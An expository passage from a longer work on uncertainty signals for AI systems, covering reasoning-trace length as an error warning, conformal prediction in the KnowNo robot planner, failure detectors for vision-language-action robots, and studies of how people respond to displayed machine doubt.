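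Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on each of 80 easy questions and gets 78 right, and 10,000 tokens on each of 20 hard questions and gets 14 right. Its error rate is 2.5 per cent on the short traces and 30 per cent on the long ones. If an engineer stopped every trace at 1,000 tokens, the model might get only eight of the hard questions right. In that case, the extra thinking helped on the hard questions, even though their error rate stayed high.

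Difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though, because wrong attempts also tend to be longer than right attempts at the same question. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. Among attempts at the same problem, shorter length predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.715 on competition problems and 0.636 on grade-school problems. The competition figure is rough because only 31 of those problems drew both right and wrong answers. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two small models, whose wrong responses were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than their right responses to the same problem.

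One likely reason wrong attempts run longer is that the model runs into contradictions and writes more while trying to repair them. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), wrong traces contain more recalculation and self-contradiction than right ones of the same length. Mallappa also looked at words such as "Wait", which often appear where a model goes back over its work. At these words, the probabilities for the next token spread out sharply, then narrowed again over about 50 tokens. This pattern looked the same in right and wrong traces, but wrong ones had slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on the competition problems.

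A count of hedging words in a reasoning trace mostly measures the trace's length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), such a count had an AUROC of 0.807 for one model on competition maths, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, after controlling for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that wrong traces had a higher density of hedging words even after allowing for length, but on only one of two sets of problems.

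On four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace for a right one, but the two groups overlapped too much for length to show whether any single answer was right. Length can also miss errors on hard problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that write far too much on trivial problems and too little on complex ones. When a model writes too little on a hard problem and gets it wrong, a length limit lets the error through.

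### Length on a new kind of question

Zellinger and Thomson took their length limits from the same 500 questions they tested, and MATH is a familiar benchmark, so their results can't show what happens under distribution shift. Althoubi came closer to testing this by running eight open models on five benchmarks, with MATH questions as the home subject and harder competitions, science and general academic questions as the new ones. For every model, the AUROC of length was lower on the new benchmarks, by 0.079 to 0.220. This drop was larger than for any other signal he tested in six of the eight models, and nearly tied for the largest in the other two.

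Question format explains part of this. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on maths problems with open answers, but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A model can pick the right option by luck, and no score taken from its output can separate lucky guesses from knowledge. But lucky guesses weaken every signal, so they don't explain why length usually lost the most. Althoubi thinks length works in open-ended maths because the amount of working varies widely with difficulty, while responses to multiple-choice questions vary less.

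Althoubi also found that length was just as good a signal in models without reasoning training, and the best value on MATH came from one of them, Gemma 3 27B. This contradicts *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025), which, by Althoubi's account, attributed the signal to reasoning training. Devic, Peale and colleagues had measured AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for models without reasoning training, mostly on knowledge and multiple-choice questions. If Althoubi is right, some of what looks like hesitation is the working that a hard maths problem needs.

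On some tasks the relationship reverses, and longer reasoning traces come with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) divided each model's responses into quarters by trace length. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter with the shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. Scores varied a great deal within each quarter, so the trend is weak, but a rule that referred the responses with the longest traces to a person would have referred slightly better answers than it kept.

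### When more thinking adds confidence but no knowledge

Many reasoning models have a setting for thinking effort, and raising it can weaken other warnings, such as the model's stated confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini for a percentage confidence at low, medium and high effort. On difficult science questions, high effort improved accuracy by 10.8 per cent and reduced calibration error by 5.5 per cent. On short factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more.

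On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Since every answer in this group is wrong, the calibration error is the average confidence. So o3-mini's average confidence rose by 7 points on questions where the extra thinking never produced a right answer.

Mei and colleagues also gave the trace to a fresh copy of the model, told it to look for flaws, and asked for a new confidence estimate for the original answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on the factual questions, but made Claude's worse. The share of Claude's answers with 90 to 95 per cent confidence nearly doubled.

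Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, studied 14 models on factual questions without a search tool. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". On SimpleQA, the short factual questions from the last section, more thinking increased the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95 per cent were on questions it had declined to answer at lower reasoning effort.

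One of its traces starts with a tentative "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details, and ends up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. The wrong answer first appeared on average 46 per cent of the way through the trace at low effort but only 17 per cent at high effort, which left much more text in which to repeat it. Zhao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that thinking helps so little here because more computing with the same model adds no information about a patternless fact such as a birthday.

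Two of the 14 models improved with longer thinking. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In about nine out of ten cases where a wrong answer was eliminated, the model declined to answer instead of finding the right answer. Longer thinking can therefore make a model either more or less likely to decline, and the drop in gpt-oss-20b's refusals was a clearer warning than a token count.

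The effort setting also makes a fixed length threshold unreliable. GPT-5 mini's average trace on SimpleQA grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens as the setting rose. A 2,000-token threshold that picked out unusual traces at low effort would flag a large share of all traces at high effort.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, report that too much thinking can reduce accuracy. On questions about who believes what about whom in a story, o3 scored 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at the highest, and DeepSeek R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. However, Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English, so some of the errors may be responses that were cut off before giving an answer.

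Thinking also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so he could compare each model with and without it. For the smaller model on MATH, two wrong answers to the same question matched 38 per cent of the time without thinking and 51 per cent with it. The rate rose in all ten of his comparisons. As a result, agreement among repeated answers became a slightly weaker warning, and its AUROC on MATH fell from 0.952 to 0.918. The models made fewer errors with thinking, but a larger share of those errors were repeated across answers, which agreement can't catch.

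### Trace length and human response times

People take longer over decisions they feel less sure about, as the first section described, and several studies have asked whether reasoning models also write longer traces on the questions that slow people down. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, cites earlier work by de Varda and colleagues in which the correlation between trace length and people's average response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task. His own experiment used a task with no correct answer. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate-speech policy, then gave the same pairs to six reasoning models.

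Pairs of posts were harder to judge when both used the same slur, because the slur no longer helped to choose between them. People took 31 per cent longer over these pairs, and the models' reasoning traces were 51 to 306 per cent longer. For single decisions, however, trace length and response time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19, so each explained at most about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. When Davidson averaged over the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of pairs produced no such rise.

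He suggests using trace length to pick out cases for human review and thinks it will work best for identifying kinds of cases. Some evidence also supports using it on single decisions. The models chose the same post as the person 51 to 63 per cent of the time on the fifth of pairs with the longest traces, compared with 75 to 95 per cent on the fifth with the shortest.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared two OpenAI open models at three effort settings on six reasoning tasks, and found that the correlation between the models' thinking time and human times hardly changed with the setting. Hu and Wang conclude that the models acquire this pattern in training. Part of any such correlation can come from question length, since a longer text takes longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removed that effect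 in a test of choosing between explanations, and still found a highly significant correlation for the larger of the same two models.

The comparison does not hold for questions that have no answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, asked people to judge whether each question was answerable and then to type either the solution or what was missing. Some were school maths problems with one essential number removed. The 83 participants they analysed recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance would predict, but took about as long over them as over answerable ones. The estimated difference was 3 per cent, though the data are consistent with anything from 13 per cent less time to 21 per cent more. The times included typing, which could hide a short pause.

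People's response times did not show which questions lacked an answer, but their words often did. The reasoning models were much worse at declining to answer. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer. The observation that information was missing typically appeared within the first quarter of the trace, and the model then kept writing.

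Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models to stop soon after that point. Traces became 44 per cent shorter on average, and the models declined unanswerable questions 14.7 per cent more accurately. Such training may make trace lengths vary less, which would make a length limit less useful as a warning. That seems worthwhile if the model says that the number is missing, because a user can understand that without a threshold.

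### What a user can see

Anyone can notice a long wait, and chat products may show the thinking time. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports that ChatGPT thought for less than five seconds when asked to count the references in a document. But a user needs to know what is normal for the model. On the MATH questions, o3 averaged 70 seconds and Qwen3 averaged 126. The wait also depends on how busy the servers are. And some newer models, such as Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.4, adjust their own thinking effort, so a user can't easily tell whether a long wait comes from a hard question or a change in effort.

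Developers who use a model through its programming interface are better placed to use this signal. Zellinger and Thomson's method needs only the number of output tokens, and Davidson recorded reasoning tokens for all six of his models, although o3 reports them in blocks of 64. He could read far less of the thinking itself, since only Gemini, of the three closed models he tested, supplied summaries of its traces. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a score based on the balance between hedging and self-checking in a trace, notes that such commercial services also withhold token probabilities and that trace length is an inconsistent signal across models. The newest models in Davidson's experiment date from spring 2026 and are small, so it is still unknown how well trace length works on the largest current systems.

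A visible trace can also mislead, particularly on unfamiliar problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the steps of models trained on school maths. Right answers nearly always came with valid steps on problems like those in training, but 31.6 per cent came with invalid steps on the hardest problems, which needed longer chains of reasoning than the training ones. Judging the answers by their steps would have meant rejecting those correct answers.

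## A robot that asks for help when several actions look plausible

When a language model plans for a robot, a wrong answer can make the robot do the wrong thing. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A model that confidently picks the metal bowl could start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, use this example in *Robots That Ask For Help* to introduce KnowNo, a system that asks a person when more than one action looks plausible. Waymo's robotaxis also ask for help, but KnowNo's rule is published and simple enough to work through by hand.

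### From probabilities to a question

KnowNo gives a language model the instruction and a text description of the objects in view. The model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter from A to E, and the probability it gives each letter is the score for that option. Scoring a single letter avoids the tiny probabilities that long answers get.

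These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past cases to choose a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen average rate. Suppose an engineer wants a rate of 90 per cent and has 99 past cases in which a person marked the right action. Each case gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. The engineer takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.75. The robot then keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25.

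If the model gives three actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the first two remain as options and the robot asks a person to choose between them. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first does, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

The engineer takes the 90th smallest score because, if a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The new score therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, and whenever that happens, the right action is in the set. For N past cases and an error rate of ε, the engineer takes the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

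The argument holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the right action was still chosen 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85. But the share of cases needing help rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

### What the 90 per cent covers

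The guarantee is an average over new cases like the past ones and over the collections of past cases that the engineer might have gathered, so the true rate for a particular collection can fall below the target. With 99 cases and a 90 per cent target, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that the true rate is below 82 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for their collection with 99 per cent probability. Marking the cases took them between one and a half and four hours.

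Ren and colleagues state that a right action in the set leads to a completed task only if the text describes the scene correctly, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the action.

The average is also a poor guide to how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases, asks in 600 and acts alone in 400. The set may lack the right action in 100 cases, and all of these could be among the 400. A quarter of the robot's unaided actions would then be wrong, even though the overall rate was exactly 90 per cent. If a wrong set contains several actions, the person can see that none of them is right and stop the robot, but if it contains only one, the robot confidently carries out the wrong action without warning anyone.

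### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which keeps the most probable actions until their probabilities add up to a preset total. They adjusted the simpler rule to match KnowNo's planning success, so that they could compare how many questions each method asked. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were available to the model. The other experiment used a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

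| Task and rule | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Toy food, simpler rule | none | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Toy food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | none | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate on the toy food, but the robot asked a question in almost every trial. It sorted three items per trial and asked at 58 per cent of the steps. The instructions in these experiments were ambiguous by design, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less. To cover several steps with one threshold, KnowNo scores each past sequence by the lowest probability that the model gave to a right action at any step. *LBAP* (2024) calls KnowNo a "basic baseline" and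 adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to actual success.

Another comparison method prompted the model 20 times with different examples and used each answer's frequency as its probability. In some cases the right option never came up, so no threshold could have included it. Sampling agreement has the same weakness when a model repeats a wrong answer.

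In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan for 87 per cent of the tasks but completed only 76 per cent. In the other 11 per cent, it failed while carrying out a correct plan, and KnowNo has no way to ask for help with those failures.

### The same model with different settings

The guarantee fails if new cases stop resembling the old ones. Suppose the robot moves to a different kitchen, where the model gives the right action a probability below 0.25 in 30 per cent of cases. The set then contains the right action only 70 per cent of the time. As with a language model on a new subject, the robot may not ask for help more often.

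Shift can occur even when the world stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and trained models the same and changed only the softmax temperature and the numerical precision of the models' weights. Operators often reduce this precision to save memory. They tested eight small models with twelve combinations of these settings.

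In one test, the models ran at low precision with a temperature of 0.5, and the target rate was 90 per cent. On MMLU-Pro's academic questions, thresholds from past cases with identical settings gave an average rate of 90.2 per cent. Thresholds from the eleven other combinations of settings gave an average of 63.9 per cent, and the worst gave 50.8. On common-sense questions the corresponding rates were 91.2, 82.7 and 78.9 per cent, and on a set of phone commands the average drop was only a few points. The drop also varied widely between models, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that would predict it.

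A temperature change can stop the robot from asking for help. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and then rescales them to add up to one, so 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 become 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. Only the first action now passes the old threshold of 0.25, so the robot no longer asks, although the model has no new information. If the second action was the right one, the robot makes a confident error where it would previously have asked for help.

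### Repairs and their assumptions

As a cautious remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser found a threshold for each of the twelve combinations and always used the most lenient one. This restored the 90 per cent rate in nearly all their tests but made the sets larger, so a robot would ask more often. It also works only if the settings in use are among those the engineer tested.

*Reweighting* is meant for a change in the inputs. The best-known version, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019, gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose 80 of 100 past cases had a tidy counter and 20 a cluttered one, and the new kitchen has the reverse mix. Each cluttered case then counts four times and each tidy case a quarter, and the engineer sets the threshold from the weighted scores. The engineer must know these proportions or estimate them well, and the right action for a given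 scene must be the same as before. The past cases must also include every kind of scene that the robot will meet, since no weight can make up for a missing one. Even when these conditions hold, the 100 weighted cases are worth only about 31 ordinary ones, because 20 of them carry 80% of the weight.

*Online adjustment*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, corrects the threshold after each case:

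new ε = ε + γ × (target − miss)

The term miss is 1 if the set lacked the right action and 0 if it contained it, and γ sets the size of the correction. With a target of 0.10 and γ of 0.05, a miss lowers ε by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises ε by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. Over a long run, the average error rate approaches the target however the cases change. But somebody has to tell the system after every case whether the right action was in the set, even when the robot acted alone and nobody was watching. The first errors after a sudden change also happen before the threshold can adapt.

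*Certified abstention* limits a different quantity, the error rate among the cases the system handles without help. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, apply it to language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route customer requests. They give each decision a risk score and try thresholds on checked cases, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if, with 90 per cent confidence, the true error rate among the answered cases is below the limit. With a limit of 10 per cent, a threshold that gives 5 errors in 100 answers passes, because the upper estimate is about 9.1 per cent, but one that gives 6 errors fails. The procedure stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system declines every case.

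This certificate also requires checked cases from the same source as the new ones. Saeed and colleagues write that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured error rates on altered data. Their learned risk score exceeded the 10 per cent limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 when the highest probability served as the score. KnowNo's rule, which is to answer only when the conformal set contains one option, exceeded it in 9 to 14. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among unaided answers, so the result mostly confirms that users shouldn't read it that way.

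### Policies that go straight from images to motion

Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without producing a list of actions for a person to choose from. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed on 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. *SAFE* trained a small network on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tested it on others. At each step, the network computes a failure score from the VLA's internal activity, much like the probes for language models.

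In simulation, the better of *SAFE*'s two versions had an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The best rival reached 0.74 on new tasks. The VLA's own output probabilities were nearly useless, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62 on new tasks for the two models that supply them. *SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms on runs like those but not missed failures. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its threshold in a similar way, but leaves out the small-sample correction and treats its error level as approximate.

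Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that robots, like image classifiers, can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on ordinary ones. They combine a distance score on the model's features with a check on whether its successive plans match. A VLA typically plans many movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. In failing runs the overlapping parts often differ, somewhat as the labels in the Uber car kept changing.

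On a precise task with blocks, plan disagreement detected one VLA's failures with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for the distance measure, where 1 is perfect detection. On a drawer task, the scores were 0.62 and 0.69. The two signals thus detect different failures. But plans also change during successful runs, so Seligmann and colleagues average the disagreement over time, giving the previous average nine-tenths of the weight. This delays the alarm, because after a sudden, lasting disagreement the average takes ten rounds of planning to reach about 65 per cent of its final level. The VLAs they tested had been fine-tuned for the tasks, so the results don't show how well the method would work on new ones.

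### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

*SAFE*'s AUROC uses the highest score at any point in a run, so an alarm raised after the robot has dropped something counts as much as one raised before. In its examples of real-robot failures, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, blame the training labels for poorly timed alarms, because the labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal start. They show one run where *SAFE*'s alarm came too early and another where it came too late.

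Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector called VLA-TuG only on the part of each failed run before things went wrong. They measured the percentage of failures each detector flagged at or before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Random alarms would score at most 20 per cent. The table gives scores on familiar and new tasks for VLA-TuG, one version of *SAFE*, and a Mahalanobis score that compares each step with past successes and failures.

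| Test | Mahalanobis, familiar / new | *SAFE*, familiar / new | VLA-TuG, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks, first VLA | 86 / 40 | 76 / 35 | 75 / 48 |
| Ten long tasks, second VLA | 71 / 29 | 74 / 51 | 71 / 47 |
| New task, known skill | 70 / 31 | 65 / 40 | 68 / 40 |
| New combination of known elements | 64 / 22 | 65 / 41 | 67 / 47 |
| New skill | 71 / 16 | 63 / 30 | 68 / 39 |
| Real robot | 43 / 20 | 45 / 25 | 48 / 26 |

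Every detector got much worse on new tasks. In the new-skill test, the Mahalanobis score was the best of the three on familiar tasks but worse than random alarms on the new skill. VLA-TuG usually held up best, but on a real robot with a new task it was hardly better than chance.

An alarm counts as early here even if it comes at the moment of failure, so the scores don't measure how much time a person would have to respond. In one group of simulated tasks, the VLA planned every 0.4 seconds. If a supervisor needed three seconds to respond, as the Uber operator did earlier on her trip, the alarm would have to come about eight planning steps ahead. A robot arm can often pause by itself and wait, so a shorter warning can still be useful. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the failure times in the videos, so the measured earliness also depends on how accurate those labels are.

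The same study tested whether alarm thresholds still kept false alarms within the target on new tasks. Conformal thresholds of the earlier kind did so in at most 21 per cent of runs. On familiar tasks, one of them had met the target in only 57 to 71 per cent of runs, but its guarantee applies to the average, so many individual runs can exceed the target. The further drop came from the new tasks.

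VLA-TuG instead tests thresholds step by step, as *SHIFT-JEV* does, and sets limits on both false alarms and missed early warnings. It returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In the runs where it returned one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of those runs and the early-warning limit in 57 to 90 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours VLA-TuG, because its figures leave out the runs with no threshold.

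Podolinsky and colleagues also used the alarm to interrupt the robot. In one simulation, the alarm paused the arm just before a bowl went into the wrong compartment of a drainer. A simple correction moved the arm to the left, and the VLA then finished the task. They presented this as a demonstration and did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

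## How people respond when a machine shows doubt

A warning can track errors and reach a person in time but still do little good, because the person may misread it, ignore it or have no useful way to act on it. Researchers have seen this happen in clinics and studied it with recorded conversations, a virtual street and animated robot arms.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can cause blindness by damaging the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In Thai clinics, nurses photograph patients' retinas, and a specialist elsewhere uses the photographs to decide who needs an examination. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics where Google was testing a neural network that graded the photographs on the spot. The clinics were in Pathum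 Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

Without the network, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got the results one to two weeks later. Some sent abnormal-looking ones by instant message, but replies still usually took days. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how severe the disease was. Several hoped the network's grades would also convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

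The network had learned from high-quality scans, and its designers made it reject any photograph below a set quality. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), an article on the study, reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for anyone without a car or the freedom to miss work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the pictures. Nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the trip unnecessary.

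This warning was hard for the nurses to miss, and it came while the patient was still in the clinic. But it was about the quality of the photograph, and a poor photograph can still show a healthy eye, so the rejection rate alone can't show how many wrong grades the rule prevented. The rule also made patients travel when the network rejected their photographs, whereas previously a distant doctor looked at the photograph first.

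A developer can raise a network's accuracy by making it reject difficult photographs. The rejected patients drop out of the calculation, so the accuracy figure can hide what happens to them. The MIT Technology Review article points out that American and European rules for medical AI focus mainly on accuracy and don't explicitly require better outcomes for patients.

A larger Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The network was 94.7 per cent accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease, and regional specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard. The trial referred 31.5 per cent of patients because of disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight, but that total doesn't show how many had to travel because of a rejected photograph. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*,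 an undated post, says that the company's system had screened more than 200,000 patients in clinics, but that figure doesn't show how common rejections were either.

Clinics can reduce rejections by taking better photographs. A report in The Hospitalist on AI eye screening in primary care at Temple University in the United States concluded that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training. *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used records from another screening system to predict which patients' pupils staff should dilate before taking the photograph. Both remedies let staff fix the problem during the same visit.

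### Judging a partner's moves from its messages

When the network withheld a grade, the Thai nurses had none to accept. Most chatbots do give an answer, and the user decides whether to trust it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied that decision with a puzzle. One player sees a target pattern of four blocks and describes the pieces needed, and the other finds them among 24 similar-looking pieces. In the games they used, a person described the pieces and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 placed them on a board the person couldn't see. If the person asked for "the pink spiral piece" and there were two, the model could pick the wrong one and report that it had placed the piece.

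The researchers showed 210 people in the UK recordings of these games, each stopped after one of the model's replies. The participants took the part of the person giving instructions. They estimated how likely it was that the model had chosen the right piece and rated how confident it sounded. Then they chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the model to explain, or give a clearer instruction. The model had chosen the right piece about 36 per cent of the time.

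Each participant saw one of five versions. One showed the model's original messages, and another also showed the board. The other three added an exact description of the piece the model had placed, and two of these also expressed uncertainty in some messages. In one, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they added hedges wherever the model's own stated uncertainty was high.

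| What participants saw | How confident the model sounded, 0–100 | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Original message, board visible | 83 | 65% | 30% |
| Description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, hedges where the model was unsure | 57 | 60% | 50% |

Participants who saw only the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. They would have stepped in on about a fifth of the moves, whether or not the model had made a mistake. On average, they estimated a 78 per cent chance that a move was right, more than double the true rate.

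People did check a confident partner when they had something to check it against, so a confident tone alone does not seem to explain this result. When the model described the piece, it sounded just as confident, but participants accepted far fewer wrong moves. When participants could see the board, it sounded almost as confident, and they accepted fewer still. The original messages gave them little to check, because the model often described its choice vaguely or repeated the person's own words.

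Adding hedges to the descriptions of wrong moves cut acceptance of those moves by a further 21 points, although the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). With this change of tone, participants who couldn't see what the model had done judged the moves about as well as those who saw the board.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied people who read answers from a language model. Poelitz and colleagues report that hedges such as "I'm not sure" in that experiment reduced both people's confidence and the share of answers they accepted. Lower acceptance is an improvement only if people reject mainly the wrong answers, which depends on which answers are hedged.

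### Hedges in the wrong places

Displayed doubt *tracks* error if it appears more often with wrong outputs than with right ones. It is merely *performed* if a designer adds it regardless of whether the output is wrong. The hedges the researchers added tracked error, since every one marked a wrong move. No real product could place hedges this way, because it would need to know the answers in advance.

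The last row of the table shows a method that a product could use. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant, and they added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough over the pieces. Although these hedges were based on the model's own probabilities, they were hardly more useful here than performed doubt. They fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69 per cent of them marked an error. But the model was wrong about 64 per cent of the time anyway, so hedges placed at random would have marked errors nearly as often. The probability that the model gave to its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.65 over all 554 recorded moves, but only 0.5, which is chance, on the moves from the early games that the study used.

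Participants still trusted the hedges. When a hedge appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87 per cent with the description alone to 49 per cent. On wrong moves with a hedge, it fell only from 57 to 41 per cent. On wrong moves without a hedge, it rose from 56 to 62 per cent. Some participants may have taken the missing hedge as reassurance, although a difference this small could be chance.

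Based on the rates in the table, adding these hedges to the descriptions of 100 moves, 36 of them right, would stop about four more wrong moves and about seven more right ones. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the hedges failed to help but not that they did harm.

Newer models might place hedges a little better. Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the same puzzle. If the software hedged whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median, it would hedge 57 to 68 per cent of the errors across the three models, but also 41 to 48 per cent of the right moves. One reason is that adding look-alike pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed the models' uncertainty. Their highest probability often moved to a look-alike instead of spreading over several pieces, much as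 the classifier in an earlier example gave a dog a 97.6 per cent probability of being a cat.

Asking a question may work better than hedging. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 22 per cent of the turns where GPT-4.1 had originally picked the wrong piece and on 11 per cent of those where GPT-4.1 had picked the right one, so its questions tracked difficulty. Almost all of the questions the models asked named the pieces the model might confuse, which told the person what to clarify. However, the link between questions and errors disappeared when the researchers described the pieces in text instead of showing pictures, and GPT-5.5, the newest of the three models, asked on only 6 per cent of turns with pictures.

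### A percentage on the front of a car

A pedestrian has even less time than a puzzle player to interpret a machine's doubt. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a self-driving car to show it. Twenty-six people, mostly students and young professionals, tried to cross a two-lane street at night in virtual reality, with no traffic lights or marked crossing. A driverless car approached from the right and always stopped for them, projecting a green zebra crossing onto the road.

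Each participant crossed four times. In two crossings, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20% beside it, and the car braked steadily. In the other two, the car slowed, sped up again and then stopped. To suggest low confidence, it slowed from 11 metres per second to 2, then sped up to 7. To suggest high confidence, it slowed to 4, then sped up to 6. Nobody explained these signals to the participants beforehand.

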